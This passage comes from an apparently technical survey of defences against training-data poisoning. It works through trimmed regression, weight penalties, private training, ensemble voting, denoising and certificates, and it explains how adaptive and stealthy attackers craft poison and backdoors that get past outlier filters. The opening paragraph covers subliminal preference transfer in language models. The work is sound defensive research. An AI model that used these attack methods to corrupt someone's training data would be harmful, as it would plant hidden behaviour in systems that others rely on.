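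Nobody yet knows what carries the preference in Phantom Transfer, so a defender does not know what to remove. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces one model's liking for tigers, learned from paraphrased text, to a single direction in the model's internal values. If that were true in general, a defender might be able to remove the direction by orthogonal projection, which works for some altered images. But when Draganov and colleagues generated training answers by pushing a model along such a direction, the preference passed on weakly, with scores below 20% in most cases, even though the answers openly praised the target. The experiments used different models and methods, so both results may be right.

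## Methods that limit the influence of each example instead

A defender can limit how far any one example can change the trained model, rather than restricting the features and values that examples can contain. This keeps information that those restrictions would discard, but it takes more computation or lowers accuracy in other ways.

### Trimmed training

TRIM fits a regression while ignoring the examples that fit worst. *Manipulating Machine Learning*, by Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, introduced it in 2018. It works like the trimmed regression that Liu and colleagues used after recovering a subspace, but it doesn't require the data to lie near one. If the training set contains n clean and p poisoned examples, the steps are:

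1. Choose n of the n + p examples at random and fit the regression to them.
2. Calculate the error on every example, including those left out.
3. Keep the n examples with the smallest errors and fit the regression again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total error stops changing.

Suppose flats sell for 100,000 euros per room, and an attacker adds a false sale of a five-room flat at a price of zero. The defender knows that one of the six sales is false, so n is 5. The first random choice leaves out the one-room flat, and the line that best fits the other five sales is price = 1 + 0.5 × rooms, with prices in units of 100,000 euros.

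| Rooms | Recorded price | Predicted price | Error | Kept for the next fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 5 (false sale) | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | No |
| 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Yes |

The false sale has the largest error, so TRIM drops it and restores the one-room flat. It then fits the line price = rooms, which matches all five genuine sales exactly. Ordinary regression on all six sales would give a slope of 0.57 instead of 1.

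TRIM can fail from a different start. If the first choice leaves out the six-room flat, the best line is horizontal at a price of 2. The six-room flat then has the largest error, so TRIM leaves it out again and stops with the false sale still included. Trying several random starts and keeping the fit with the lowest total squared error would avoid this failure here, because that error is 10 in the bad fit and 0 in the good one.

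TRIM also comes with a limit on the damage. Write α for p/n. The best possible choice of n examples has a total error no higher than the clean model's total error on the n clean examples. At most αn of the chosen examples are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. For unpenalised regression, the average squared error on those clean examples is therefore at most

clean model's average squared error × 1 / (1 − α)

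When α is 20%, the factor is 1.25. But the limit applies only to the best choice of examples, which TRIM may not find, and it doesn't cover the clean examples that choice leaves out.

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on predicting house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with poison making up 4% to 20% of the combined training set. At 20%, the strongest attack on a LASSO model changed the median patient's predicted dose by 139%. TRIM kept the average squared error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's, or below it, on all three tasks, and ran in about 0.02 seconds on the house price data. Older methods for coping with outliers did much worse. On the house prices, one of them, Huber regression, had more than three times the error of an undefended ridge model, because the poison resembled genuine data.

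The main practical difficulty with TRIM is that the defender must specify p, the number of poisoned examples. If a training set has 1,000 clean and 100 poisoned examples and the defender guesses 50, at least 50 poisoned examples stay in. If the defender guesses 200, TRIM discards at least 100 clean examples, probably the most unusual ones. A defender who has a trusted sample can try several values of p and compare the errors on that sample. TRIM also can't remove poison that fits the model well, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed stealthy attacks to get past regression defences.

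### Penalties on large weights

A penalty on large weights also limits what one example can do. Take a linear model without a constant, trained with a convex loss and the ridge penalty of strength λ. An example's gradient shows how the weights would have to change to raise the loss on that example fastest. If no example's gradient can be longer than G, replacing m of the N training examples moves the weights by at most

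2Gm / (λN)

This is because each replacement changes the slope of the average loss by at most 2G/N, and the penalty pulls the weights back with strength λ.

For example, if G is 1 and N is 1,000, replacing 30 examples can move the weights by at most 0.6 when λ is 0.1, and by at most 6 when λ is 0.01. A stronger penalty gives more protection, but it also shrinks the weights that clean data supports.

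For logistic regression, G is the length of the longest permitted feature vector, so halving that length by value reduction halves the limit if λ stays the same. Squared error is harder to control because its gradient also grows with the prediction error.

A penalty alone can be far too weak. On the house-price data, the strongest attack by Jagielski and colleagues raised the error of ridge regression 60-fold, even though every feature and price had to lie between 0 and 1. Choosing λ on a trusted sample helps, as the earlier experiments with digits showed, but it doesn't replace a limit on the values.

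### Gradient limits and private training

A neural network learns in small steps, each based on the average gradient of a batch of examples. Differentially private training, which researchers developed to stop models from revealing their training data, changes each step in two ways:

1. It clips each example's gradient g to a maximum length C, by multiplying g by C/‖g‖ if g is longer than C.
2. It adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients before updating the weights.

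Suppose a batch of 100 gradients contains 99 of length 1 and a poisoned one of length 50. The poisoned gradient contributes up to 0.5 to the average without clipping, but only 0.01 if clipping limits each gradient to a length C of 1. Cinà and colleagues describe large gradients as typical of poisoned examples, because a larger gradient gives an example more influence.

The noise makes it possible to guarantee that changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small extra probability δ. (This ε measures privacy, not the poisoning rate.) Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of misclassifying a certain image. With ε at 1, and ignoring δ, one poisoned example can raise this to at most 2.7%, and three to at most 20%. With five, the limit is above 100%, so there is no guarantee.

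Clipping limits a gradient's length but not its direction. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) controls the direction with gradient matching, the targeted attack described earlier that JPEG compression stopped. The attack altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 images so that their gradients pointed in the direction that would make the network misclassify the target, and no single image needed much influence. Private training could push the attack's success rate below 15%, but only by giving up more than 20 points of accuracy.

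Later results are somewhat better. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) found that private training cut the success rate of the gradient matching attack from 65% to 4% but lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 76.0%. When they fine-tuned a pretrained network instead, private training cut the success rate of another attack from 100% to 7% without lowering accuracy.

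The number of trainable weights may explain part of this difference. Private training adds noise to every trainable weight, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of their number. A ten-class linear classifier on a frozen ResNet-18 has only 5,130 trainable weights. With the same clipping limit, the noise would be about 46 times shorter than for the whole network. Freezing a trusted extractor should therefore greatly reduce the accuracy lost to private training.

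Hong and colleagues say the formal guarantee is valid on CIFAR-10 only if the attacker alters a single image. The attacks in their study could alter 500, so none of this protection comes from the guarantee.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

Voting gives a guarantee that covers more poisoned examples. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into k parts, train one model on each and let the models vote. They assign each example to a part based only on its content. For images, they add up the pixel values and use the remainder after dividing by k. Adding an example therefore doesn't move any others to a different part, so it can affect only one model.

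If the winning label leads by 2m + 1 votes, m corrupted models cannot change the result. Suppose 51 models vote 32 to 19 that a message is spam, a lead of 13. Each corrupted model that switches sides reduces the lead by two, so six would still leave a lead of 1, and the attacker needs at least seven. Adding or deleting an example counts as one change, but editing one counts as two, because the edited version may join a different part.

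The defender can calculate this guarantee for each prediction knowing only how many examples the attack changes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee the correct answer for at least half the test images of handwritten digits even if an attacker added or deleted more than 500 training images, or about 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, they could guarantee this against only nine added or deleted images, or 0.02%. When the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images and take only the labels from its own part of the training set. The guarantee for half the test images then holds against over 600 false labels on the digits and over 300 on CIFAR-10.

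The drawback is that each model has much less data to learn from. With 250 parts, each model would be trained on only 200 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Hong and colleagues tested an ensemble of 250 models with a run-off, in which all the models choose between the two leading labels. Its accuracy was only 70.2%, about 22 points below that of an undefended network. It also reduced the success rate of gradient matching to 10%, even though the attack altered 500 images, far more than the guarantees for CIFAR-10 cover. The guarantees assume the worst possible attack, and real attacks can be much weaker.

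*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data more finely and gives each small part to several models. There may be little room to improve on simple voting, though. Wang and colleagues show that, if the lethal dose conjecture is true, simple voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model learns from as few examples as possible.

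### Splitting the features among the models

Voting among models trained on separate sets of examples fails if an attacker controls one feature in every example. In a weather network, for instance, someone who tampers with one sensor can corrupt its reading in every row, and so corrupt every model.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, split the data by feature instead of by example. Each model sees every example but only its own share of the features, so a corrupted feature can change only one vote, even if the attacker alters it in every training example and in the test input. The rule for the lead is the same, but m now counts features.

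This is a form of feature reduction, because each model uses only a few features and the ensemble can't learn combinations of features that belong to different models. For example, if age and employment status are in different models, no model can detect that a loan applicant is both under 20 and retired. The ensemble as a whole still uses every feature.

The table shows two settings for each dataset. "Features tolerated" is the number of features an attacker could control while at least half of all test predictions remain correct. For the two regression tasks, a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature or 15% of the true house price. In image datasets, each pixel is one feature.

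| Dataset | Features | Features tolerated, weaker setting | Clean accuracy (%) | Features tolerated, stronger setting | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 10 | 75.0 | 13 | 62.4 |
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 96.1 | 12 | 87.2 |
| Weather | 128 | 1 | 85.3 | 4 | 76.1 |
| House prices | 352 | 1 | 84.6 | 3 | 65.5 |

Dividing the features among more models increases the tolerance but lowers accuracy, because each model uses fewer features. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks reach about 94%, even the setting with the weaker guarantee loses roughly 19 points. With 180 models, the ensemble correctly classified 41.6% of the test images with a guarantee that altering any 24 pixels would not change the prediction.

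Certified accuracy also depends on how the defender divides the features among the models. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so giving each model pixels spread evenly across the image raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 points over a random division. On the tabular datasets, neither method was consistently better.

The regression ensembles take the median prediction instead of a vote. *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Hammoudeh, 2023) also uses the median to combine predictions from models trained on separate examples.

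The method suits data from many independent sources, such as sensors or credit agencies. It is poorly suited to the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which alters tens of thousands of words and so would affect every model. The main guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not change the labels.

### Denoising every training image

Hong and colleagues defend against poisoning by denoising the training images. They add random noise to every image to cover up small alterations, remove the noise with a pretrained diffusion model (a type of image generator), and train on the result. The defender doesn't need to know which images are poisoned.

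To get a guarantee, the defender repeats the whole process with fresh noise many times and lets the resulting models vote. If at least a share q of the models would choose the winning label, and q is above one half, then with high probability no alteration smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

can change the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations below which a share q of a bell curve lies. With σ at 0.25 and q at 99%, the limit is 0.58.

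This guarantee is very weak, because the limit applies to the total alteration across all the training images. In the attacks that Hong and colleagues tested with this measure, the alteration to a single image could be as large as 3.5 to 6.5. They trained 10,000 models to calculate such guarantees, each taking 15 seconds.

In practice, training one model on denoised images stopped most attacks. The next table compares denoising at σ = 0.1 with other defences on CIFAR-10. Bullseye polytope is the attack on the fine-tuned network, and gradient matching is the one on the network trained from scratch. "Friendly noise" adds noise designed to reduce accuracy as little as possible.

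| Defence | Fine-tuned: accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned: attack success (%) | From scratch: accuracy (%) | From scratch: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 100 | 92.3 | 65 |
| Private training | 93.9 | 7 | 76.0 | 4 |
| Adversarial training | 90.3 | 96 | 66.5 | 2 |
| Vote of 250 models | – | – | 70.2 | 10 |
| Friendly noise | 90.2 | 10 | 87.6 | 8 |
| Denoising | 93.5 | 0 | 86.5 | 9 |

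Denoising reduces accuracy negligibly in fine-tuning but by about six points in training from scratch, although Hong and colleagues describe the loss as negligible. In training from scratch, friendly noise did slightly better than denoising on both measures, but it offers no guarantee. Denoising was also less effective against a backdoor called Sleeper Agent, which succeeded 17% of the time with denoising and 35% without a defence.

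Raising the noise level σ to 0.25 reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 9% to 3%, but accuracy fell much further, to 71.9%. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised accuracy to 79.0%, and the attack then never succeeded.

### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary adversarial training, which alters the inputs, barely affected the bullseye polytope attack. Hong and colleagues suspect that the poisoned images already act like the altered images that adversarial training creates, so the training adds little.

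Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, simulate false labels instead. Their method, FLORAL, trains a support vector machine that gives each training example a weight between 0 and a fixed limit. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the examples with the largest weights, since they have the most influence on the boundary between the classes.
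2. Flip the labels of a random half of these examples.
3. Adjust the weights slightly to fit the new labels, then bring any weight outside the limits back within them.

The limit on the weights bounds each example's influence, and the flipping discourages the model from depending on a few examples. Bal and colleagues tested FLORAL on film reviews, using features from the language model RoBERTa:

| False labels in the training data | FLORAL (%) | Ordinary support vector machine (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
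|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| 25% | 89.0 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| 40% | 86.4 | 85.8 | 77.2 |

With 40% false labels, FLORAL was 9.2 points more accurate than RoBERTa. An ordinary support vector machine on the same features was 8.6 points more accurate than RoBERTa, so FLORAL's simulated attacks added only 0.6 points. They helped more on a small artificial dataset with 20% false labels, where accuracy was 86.5% with FLORAL and 77.1% with an ordinary support vector machine. FLORAL has no guarantee against a given number of false labels, and it doesn't simulate poisoned features.

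Ordinary adversarial training relies on gradients, which decision trees don't have. *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (Paracha, 2025) therefore introduces SecureLearn, which combines data cleaning with "feature-oriented" adversarial training. SecureLearn kept accuracy above 90% against three attacks and reduced accuracy by about 3% on average. But on handwritten digits, a naive Bayes classifier correctly identified as few as 57% of the examples in a class on average, while neural networks identified at least 97%.

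### When to use these methods, and when to combine them with reduction

The choice depends first on what the attacker controls. If an outsider can add only a few examples and every feature is useful, limiting the influence of each example makes more sense than discarding features. Voting is the best option if the defender needs a guarantee for individual predictions and has enough compute to train many models. TRIM needs much less compute and suits regression, if the defender can reasonably estimate how much of the data is poisoned.

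These methods offer little protection against unlearnable data. TRIM assumes that most examples are clean, and every model in a vote would learn from altered images. JPEG compression doesn't depend on a clean majority, and it may also be enough against a few faintly altered images. In the earlier test, it stopped gradient matching with about the same loss of accuracy as denoising, though the two studies used different settings. It also requires no image generator.

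Capping values combines well with almost all of these methods. In TRIM, it stops an enormous price from dominating the first fit. With a weight penalty, it lowers the limit on each example's influence. Outlier filters can similarly limit the influence of examples whose values are all within their caps.

Using fewer features can also make voting more robust if it lets each model learn from less data. If each model needs 1,000 examples to work well, a training set of 50,000 is enough to train 50 models, and even a unanimous vote can withstand only 24 corrupted examples. With a short list of trusted features, each model might need only 200 examples. The same data would then be enough for 250 models, and a unanimous vote could withstand 124 corrupted examples.

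But the defender has to choose the features, caps and filters in advance or calculate them separately within each part of the data. If the defender calculates them from the whole training set, one poisoned example can affect all 250 models, and the guarantee no longer holds.

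## Testing the reduced model against an attacker who knows the limits

A test shows only how well a defence works against the attacks it includes. Many published attacks are not designed to get around defences, so a cap or filter may remove all the poison when a defender reuses one. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and looks for the most harmful examples that its limits still permit, so a useful test has to include such an attacker.

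### The worst example inside a box

Suppose a spam filter counts two words, "free" and "meeting", and accepts counts from 0 to 10, so every permitted email is a point in a square. The filter subtracts the count of "meeting" from the count of "free" and marks the email as spam if the result is positive. With "free" listed first, typical counts are (2, 6) for legitimate email and (6, 2) for spam. The attacker wants the filter to block legitimate email and can add emails labeled "spam" to the training data.

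| Poisoned email, labelled "spam" | Free | Meeting | Accepted? | Score | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old attack that ignores the limits | 0 | 100 | No | – | – |
| Copy of a typical legitimate email | 2 | 6 | Yes | −4 | 5 |
| Corner of the box | 0 | 10 | Yes | −10 | 11 |

A defender who tests only the first email will conclude that the limits stop the attack completely. The email in the corner has the highest loss of any permitted email with this label. A linear score adds a separate contribution from each word, so the attacker can set each count to whichever end of its range gives the higher loss.

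If the defender lowers the cap to 6, the worst email moves to (0, 6). If the defender instead keeps the cap at 10 and limits the two counts to a total of 8, it moves to (0, 8). The search therefore has to restart after every change to the limits. It also has to continue as the filter retrains, because new weights can make a different corner the worst.

Real attacks behave similarly. When Steinhardt and colleagues ran an attack on handwritten digits that could place points anywhere in the permitted region, it placed most of them close to a single point on the edge.

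### Attacks designed around the filters

Koh and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on linear models with five outlier filters. Two were the sphere and slab filters, which limit an example's distance from its class centre. A third discarded examples that an initial model fitted badly, and a fourth discarded examples far from their nearest neighbours. The fifth, like the PCA traffic detector, discarded examples far outside the main subspace. Each filter removed 5% of each class.

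The attacks grouped the poison to fool filters that react strongly to a few points. A poisoned example in a group has near neighbours, so it doesn't look isolated. A group can also pull the subspace towards itself, which shrinks its residuals. The sphere and slab filters are more stable, because a little poison hardly moves the class centres. For these, the attacker searched only among examples within the filter's limits.

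An attacker can sometimes group poisoned points without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, copies of just two distinct poisoned points, one per class, can do anything that a more varied set of the same size can. The proof assumes that the permitted region is fixed and convex. Testing also takes less computation in these cases, since the tester has far fewer distinct points to search for.

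The table gives the error with 3% poison. The attacks had to work whichever of the five filters the defender used, so the last column shows the error with the filter that worked best.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Permitted values | Clean error (%) | Poisoned error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 5,116 | Whole numbers from 0 | 2.9 | 23.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | Whole numbers from 0 | 11.9 | 29.2 |
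| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | Any number | 1.3 | 8 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0 to 1 | 0.7 | Almost unchanged |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 60,000 | 784 | 0 to 1 | 7.5 | 13.7 |

On Enron, a basic version of the attack, similar to earlier attacks, could not raise the error above 10%. A defender who tested only this version would have concluded that 3% poison adds about 7 points of error, when it can add at least 21. Removing the subspace and nearest-neighbour filters would not have made the attacks any more effective.

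The text datasets also require whole-number word counts, which makes the attacker's job harder. The attacker first calculates fractional counts and then rounds them at random. If a poisoned email has an average count of 0.01 for each of 1,000 words, its feature vector has a length of about 0.3. After rounding, about ten of the words have a count of 1 and the length is about 3.2, so a sphere filter that would accept the fractional email may reject the rounded one. Koh and colleagues raised the error on Enron by a few points by accounting for this growth when they designed the poison. A tester who designs poison for the full data and only then rounds or bins it will therefore make value reduction look safer than it is.

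They also found that a stronger penalty on large weights generally increased the damage when the defender used the sphere filter. The penalty made it harder for the model to fit both the clean examples and the poison. This is a good reason to test a penalty and a reduction together, even if each works alone.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, which is more than most real attackers would know. The filters were also fully automatic, whereas a person might have noticed that the word counts in a poisoned email didn't match any sensible message.

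### What a certificate adds

A successful attack sets only a lower limit on the worst possible damage. A certificate is a calculated upper limit that no attack of a given kind can exceed. Steinhardt and colleagues calculate one for models with a convex loss, such as linear support vector machines, and a fixed permitted region:

highest loss under attack ≤ clean loss of w + ε × highest loss of w on any permitted example

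Here ε is the poisoning rate. The bound based on projected size has the same form and a similar proof, but uses the weights of the clean model. This limit holds for any set of weights w, so Steinhardt and colleagues search for the weights that give the lowest limit.

In the box example, the highest loss on a permitted email is 11. If the clean loss is 0.10 and ε is 3%, the limit is 0.10 + 0.03 × 11, or 0.43. Halving the weights lowers the highest loss to 6. Even if the clean loss then rises to 0.20, the limit falls to 0.20 + 0.03 × 6, or 0.38. The error rate can't exceed the average hinge loss, so no attack could make the filter misclassify more than 38% of emails.

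At each step, the search also finds the permitted example that the current weights fit worst. Together, these examples form a candidate attack, so one calculation gives both a lower and an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the defender's remaining uncertainty.

The certificate depends on the assumptions that the training set is large enough for the loss on clean training data to be close to the loss on test data, and that removing outliers from the clean data would hardly change the model. Tight limits can break the second assumption. When the limits are caps, a defender can avoid this problem by capping the clean data first and then calculating the certificate on the result.

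On the image datasets, MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, filters with the true class centres had kept the error at or below 4% with 30% poison, and the certificates put the limit at 7% and 10%. But on IMDB, a text dataset, 3% poison had raised the error from 12% to 23%. The certified limits for IMDB and Enron, the other text dataset, were also far above the damage that the attacks achieved, partly because they left out the whole-number requirement.

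The later attack by Koh and colleagues reached 29% on IMDB. They used different filters, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but results usually move in this direction when researchers find better attacks.

These certificates require clean data, so they are useful for comparing designs on trusted datasets but don't guarantee a deployed model's performance. They also assume fixed limits, so they don't apply if the defender recalculates the limits from suspect data.

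Finding the exact worst-case damage is possible only for very small problems. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) writes the choice of poison, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. If the solver finishes, it gives the worst attack and the exact damage. If it runs out of time, the best attack it has found gives a lower limit on the worst-case damage, and its upper bound is still a valid certificate. For a linear model with 100 training points, the solver found the exact answer within an hour only for up to five flipped labels. Each answer also applies to only one starting point for training and one order of the data.

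Faster methods, such as *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), calculate looser limits for models trained by gradient descent. In experiments by Sosnin and colleagues, existing methods of this type could guarantee only 0% accuracy. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) provides certificates against an attacker who changes the poison while the model is learning, which would suit a spam filter that retrains every week.

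### Stealthy poison in regression

An attacker can also give up some damage per example to make the poison look normal, and then add more of it. In their 2026 study of regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues simulate an attacker who maximises

a × damage − (1 − a) × risk of detection

When a is 1, the attacker cares only about damage, and when a is 0.1, the attacker cares mostly about stealth. The risk of detection is low when the clean model's error is about as large on the poisoned examples as on genuine ones.

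This can defeat TRIM, which repeatedly discards the examples that fit worst. Suppose 1,000 genuine house prices follow a bell curve around the model's predictions, with a standard deviation of 20,000 euros. An attacker adds 300 false sales, each 20,000 euros below the correct price. The predictions fall by about 4,600 euros, leaving each false sale about 15,400 euros from its prediction. Roughly 450 genuine sales are further than that from their predictions. If TRIM is set to discard 300 sales, its first round will discard only genuine ones. About two-thirds of these will be sales above the predicted price, so removing them will lower the predictions further.

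Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on data about loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances, with poison making up as much as 45% of the combined training set. They compared TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which looks for examples with unusual gradients. They scored each defence by the percentage by which it reduced the model's error, so a defence that raises the error from 0.20 to 0.25 scores −25%.

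Without a defence, stealthier attacks did less damage. But when the attacker cared mostly about stealth, most of the defences had negative scores, meaning they were worse than no defence. Even when the attacker ignored stealth, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned. The attacker didn't know which defence the model used, so an adaptive attacker might have done more damage.

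The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defences, because the researchers set them to discard 40% of the training data however much of it was poisoned. With 5% poison, that removes at least 37% of the genuine examples. This may explain some of the harm at low poisoning rates, but it can't explain why TRIM and SEVER generally did worse as the rate rose towards 40%.

BayesClean, the proposed defence, uses Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a value for each example and measures how uncertain that prediction is. Poison that conflicts with the clean data increases this uncertainty. BayesClean accepts examples close to the prediction, flags those further away for inspection and rejects the furthest. The cutoffs depend on the uncertainty, so the defender doesn't have to guess how many examples are poisoned.

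BayesClean did about as well as the other defences at low poisoning rates, and better than most of them when more than 20–30% of the data was poisoned, even by stealthy attacks. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up 24% of the data, although it was given their exact number, while BayesClean still worked at 30%. BayesClean did less well with neural networks, and sometimes made them worse.

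These results are promising, but the attack did not account for BayesClean. The experiments also rejected the flagged examples, keeping only those within half a standard deviation of the prediction. If the errors of clean examples follow a bell curve, this rule keeps only about 38% of the clean examples. BayesClean therefore needs to be tested both against an attacker who adapts to it and on data with no poison.

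### A test procedure

The following procedure applies these lessons to a model with fewer features or values.

1. **Fix the limits.** Write down the features, caps, bins and filters, and the order in which the pipeline applies them. If it calculates any of them from the training data, the simulated attacker must be able to influence that calculation.
2. **State the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget.** Say whether the attacker controls features, labels or both, and give the budget as a number of examples as well as a poisoning rate. Assume that the attacker knows the limits and the training method. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that relying on secrecy is poor security practice, and a determined attacker can often work out how a system behaves.
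3. **Attack with the limits as constraints.** Use several kinds of attack, including a stealthy one, and check that the poisoned examples survive the whole pipeline. A failed adaptive attack is only weak evidence of safety. Noise adapted to JPEG compression failed in 2023, for instance, but later designs survived compression better.
4. **Calculate a certificate if one exists for the model.** If the gap between the certificate and the strongest attack is wide, report both numbers.
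5. **Repeat the test at several poisoning rates.** Include a rate of zero, and use different random divisions of the data at each rate. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues averaged ten divisions.
6. **Compare the result with an undefended model.** Design a separate attack for each model, with the same budget.

The last step is easy to get wrong. Here is an invented set of results for a 3% poisoning rate:

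| Model | Error with no poison (%) | Attack designed for the full model (%) | Attack designed for the reduced model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Reduced | 5 | 6 | 21 |

The fair comparison is between the highest error in each row, 25% for the full model and 21% for the reduced one, so the reduction removes only 4 points of error. It would seem to remove 19 points if the tester used only the attack designed for the full model.

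### Signs of a misleading test

Published tests are often too easy. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 defences against backdoors. More than 73% of the tests used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the newest of the five most common attacks dated from 2021. About 58% of the studies considered an adaptive attacker. That conflicts with the review's introduction, which says researchers "almost never" test defences this way, though a study can consider such an attacker without testing thoroughly against one.

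Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. Several defences that worked on small images failed on ImageNet, where only one stopped the backdoors and kept the model accurate. Easier tests are still necessary, because one of the oldest and simplest backdoor attacks succeeded 94% of the time against one defence.

Some results should make a defender suspect the test itself:

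- The damage falls as the budget grows, as it did with some published attacks on Enron, or an informed attacker does less damage than an uninformed one. In both cases, the search for poison has failed.
- The attack does no harm even without the limits and with a very large budget. There is probably a mistake in the attack.
- The attack relies on gradients, but the pipeline rounds or bins the features. A small change to a feature then usually has no effect, so the attack may get stuck even if harmful examples exist.
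- The attack rarely succeeds, but the model is also rarely right. On CIFAR-100, some defences stopped a subtle backdoor only by reducing accuracy to below 10%.
- The tester chose the caps or filter settings after seeing how they performed against the same poison. A new attack may do much better.
- The report gives only an average over randomly chosen targets. An average success rate of 10% could mean that every input is slightly vulnerable, or that one input in ten is completely exposed. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* recommends that defenders identify the most vulnerable inputs and protect those specifically.

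## Measuring the accuracy lost and deciding whether it is worth it

Limiting features and their values helps only when someone poisons the data, and otherwise it usually just lowers accuracy. A defender therefore has to measure both effects and weigh them by how often attacks are likely to happen.

### The four accuracies

The comparison needs a full model and a reduced one, each trained on clean data and on poisoned data:

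1. Train both models on the same clean data. Tune each one separately, because a penalty that suits 100 features may not suit ten.
2. Train both models on the same poisoned data. Use at least two poisoned sets, one designed against each model, and record each model's lowest accuracy.
3. Test every trained model on the same unaltered examples. Nobody should have used these examples to choose features, caps or settings.
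4. Repeat everything at least five times with different random divisions of the data, and report the spread as well as the average.

Here is an invented result, with the standard deviation over five runs after each average:

| Model | Accuracy after clean training (%) | Accuracy after poisoned training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 95.0 ± 0.6 | 80.0 ± 4.0 |
| Reduced | 93.5 ± 0.7 | 88.0 ± 1.5 |

The defense loses L = 1.5 points of accuracy on clean data and gains G = 8 points under attack. G already includes the loss on clean data, so the defender should not subtract L from it.

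L can be reliable even though the two models' clean accuracies vary between runs by almost half as much as the difference between them. If both models use the same division of the data in each run, the defender can calculate L separately for each run. Losses of 1.2, 1.6, 1.4, 1.9 and 1.4 points average 1.5 and have a standard deviation of only 0.26, so the true loss is probably between 1.2 and 1.8 points.

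The size of the test set matters too. With 1,000 test emails, a loss of 0.3 points is only three emails.

### Testing a range of settings

A single setting can make a reduction look much better or worse than it is, so the defender should test several and plot the accuracy at each. *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for this. It compared 15 feature selection methods on 71 real tabular datasets, keeping five different numbers of features each time. For datasets with up to 100 features, it kept one sixth, two sixths and so on up to five sixths of them. For larger datasets, it raised the number of features to the power of each of those fractions, so a table with 4,096 features would be tested with 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. This puts more of the tests at the low end, where accuracy is likely to change fastest.

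Each feature-selection method's score is how much it reduced the error compared with a random choice of features. With the prediction model TabICLv2, the scores of different selection methods differed by up to 15.8 points. For any one selection method, changing the prediction model changed the score by at most 5.4 points, so a better model can't make up for a poor choice of features.

The F-test, a simple statistical test of each feature separately, combined good accuracy with the most stable selections. But these scores don't measure the accuracy lost compared with a model that uses every feature, so a defender should add that model to the curve. The stability results also come from resampling the data, not from poisoning it.

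Choosing the best point on a curve tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and each measured accuracy has a random error of about 0.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will look about 0.9 points better than it is. This is why the test examples must not be used to choose the setting.

The strength of the attack needs a range as well. In their study of image compression, Liu and colleagues varied the share of CIFAR-10 training images altered with error-minimising noise:

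| Share of images altered | No reduction (%) | Greyscale (%) | JPEG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 92.4 | 85.4 |
| 20% | 93.6 | 92.6 | 84.8 |
| 40% | 92.6 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| 60% | 91.1 | 92.2 | 84.9 |
| 80% | 86.6 | 91.0 | 84.9 |
| 90% | 79.6 | 89.7 | 84.4 |
| All | 21.1 | 93.0 | 81.5 |

Greyscale starts to help between 40% and 60%, and JPEG only between 80% and 90%. Below those ranges, G is negative and the reduction lowers accuracy even under attack. A defender who tested only the setting in the last row would expect gains of 72 and 60 points.

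### Why complex tasks should lose more

A simple task may depend on one strong feature and a complex task on many weak ones. Suppose two tasks each have two equally common classes and 100 independent features, and every feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the simple task, one feature separates the class averages by 4 and the other 99 are useless. In the complex task, every feature separates them by 0.4.

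If k equally useful features each separate the classes by d, the lowest possible error is

Φ(−d√k / 2)

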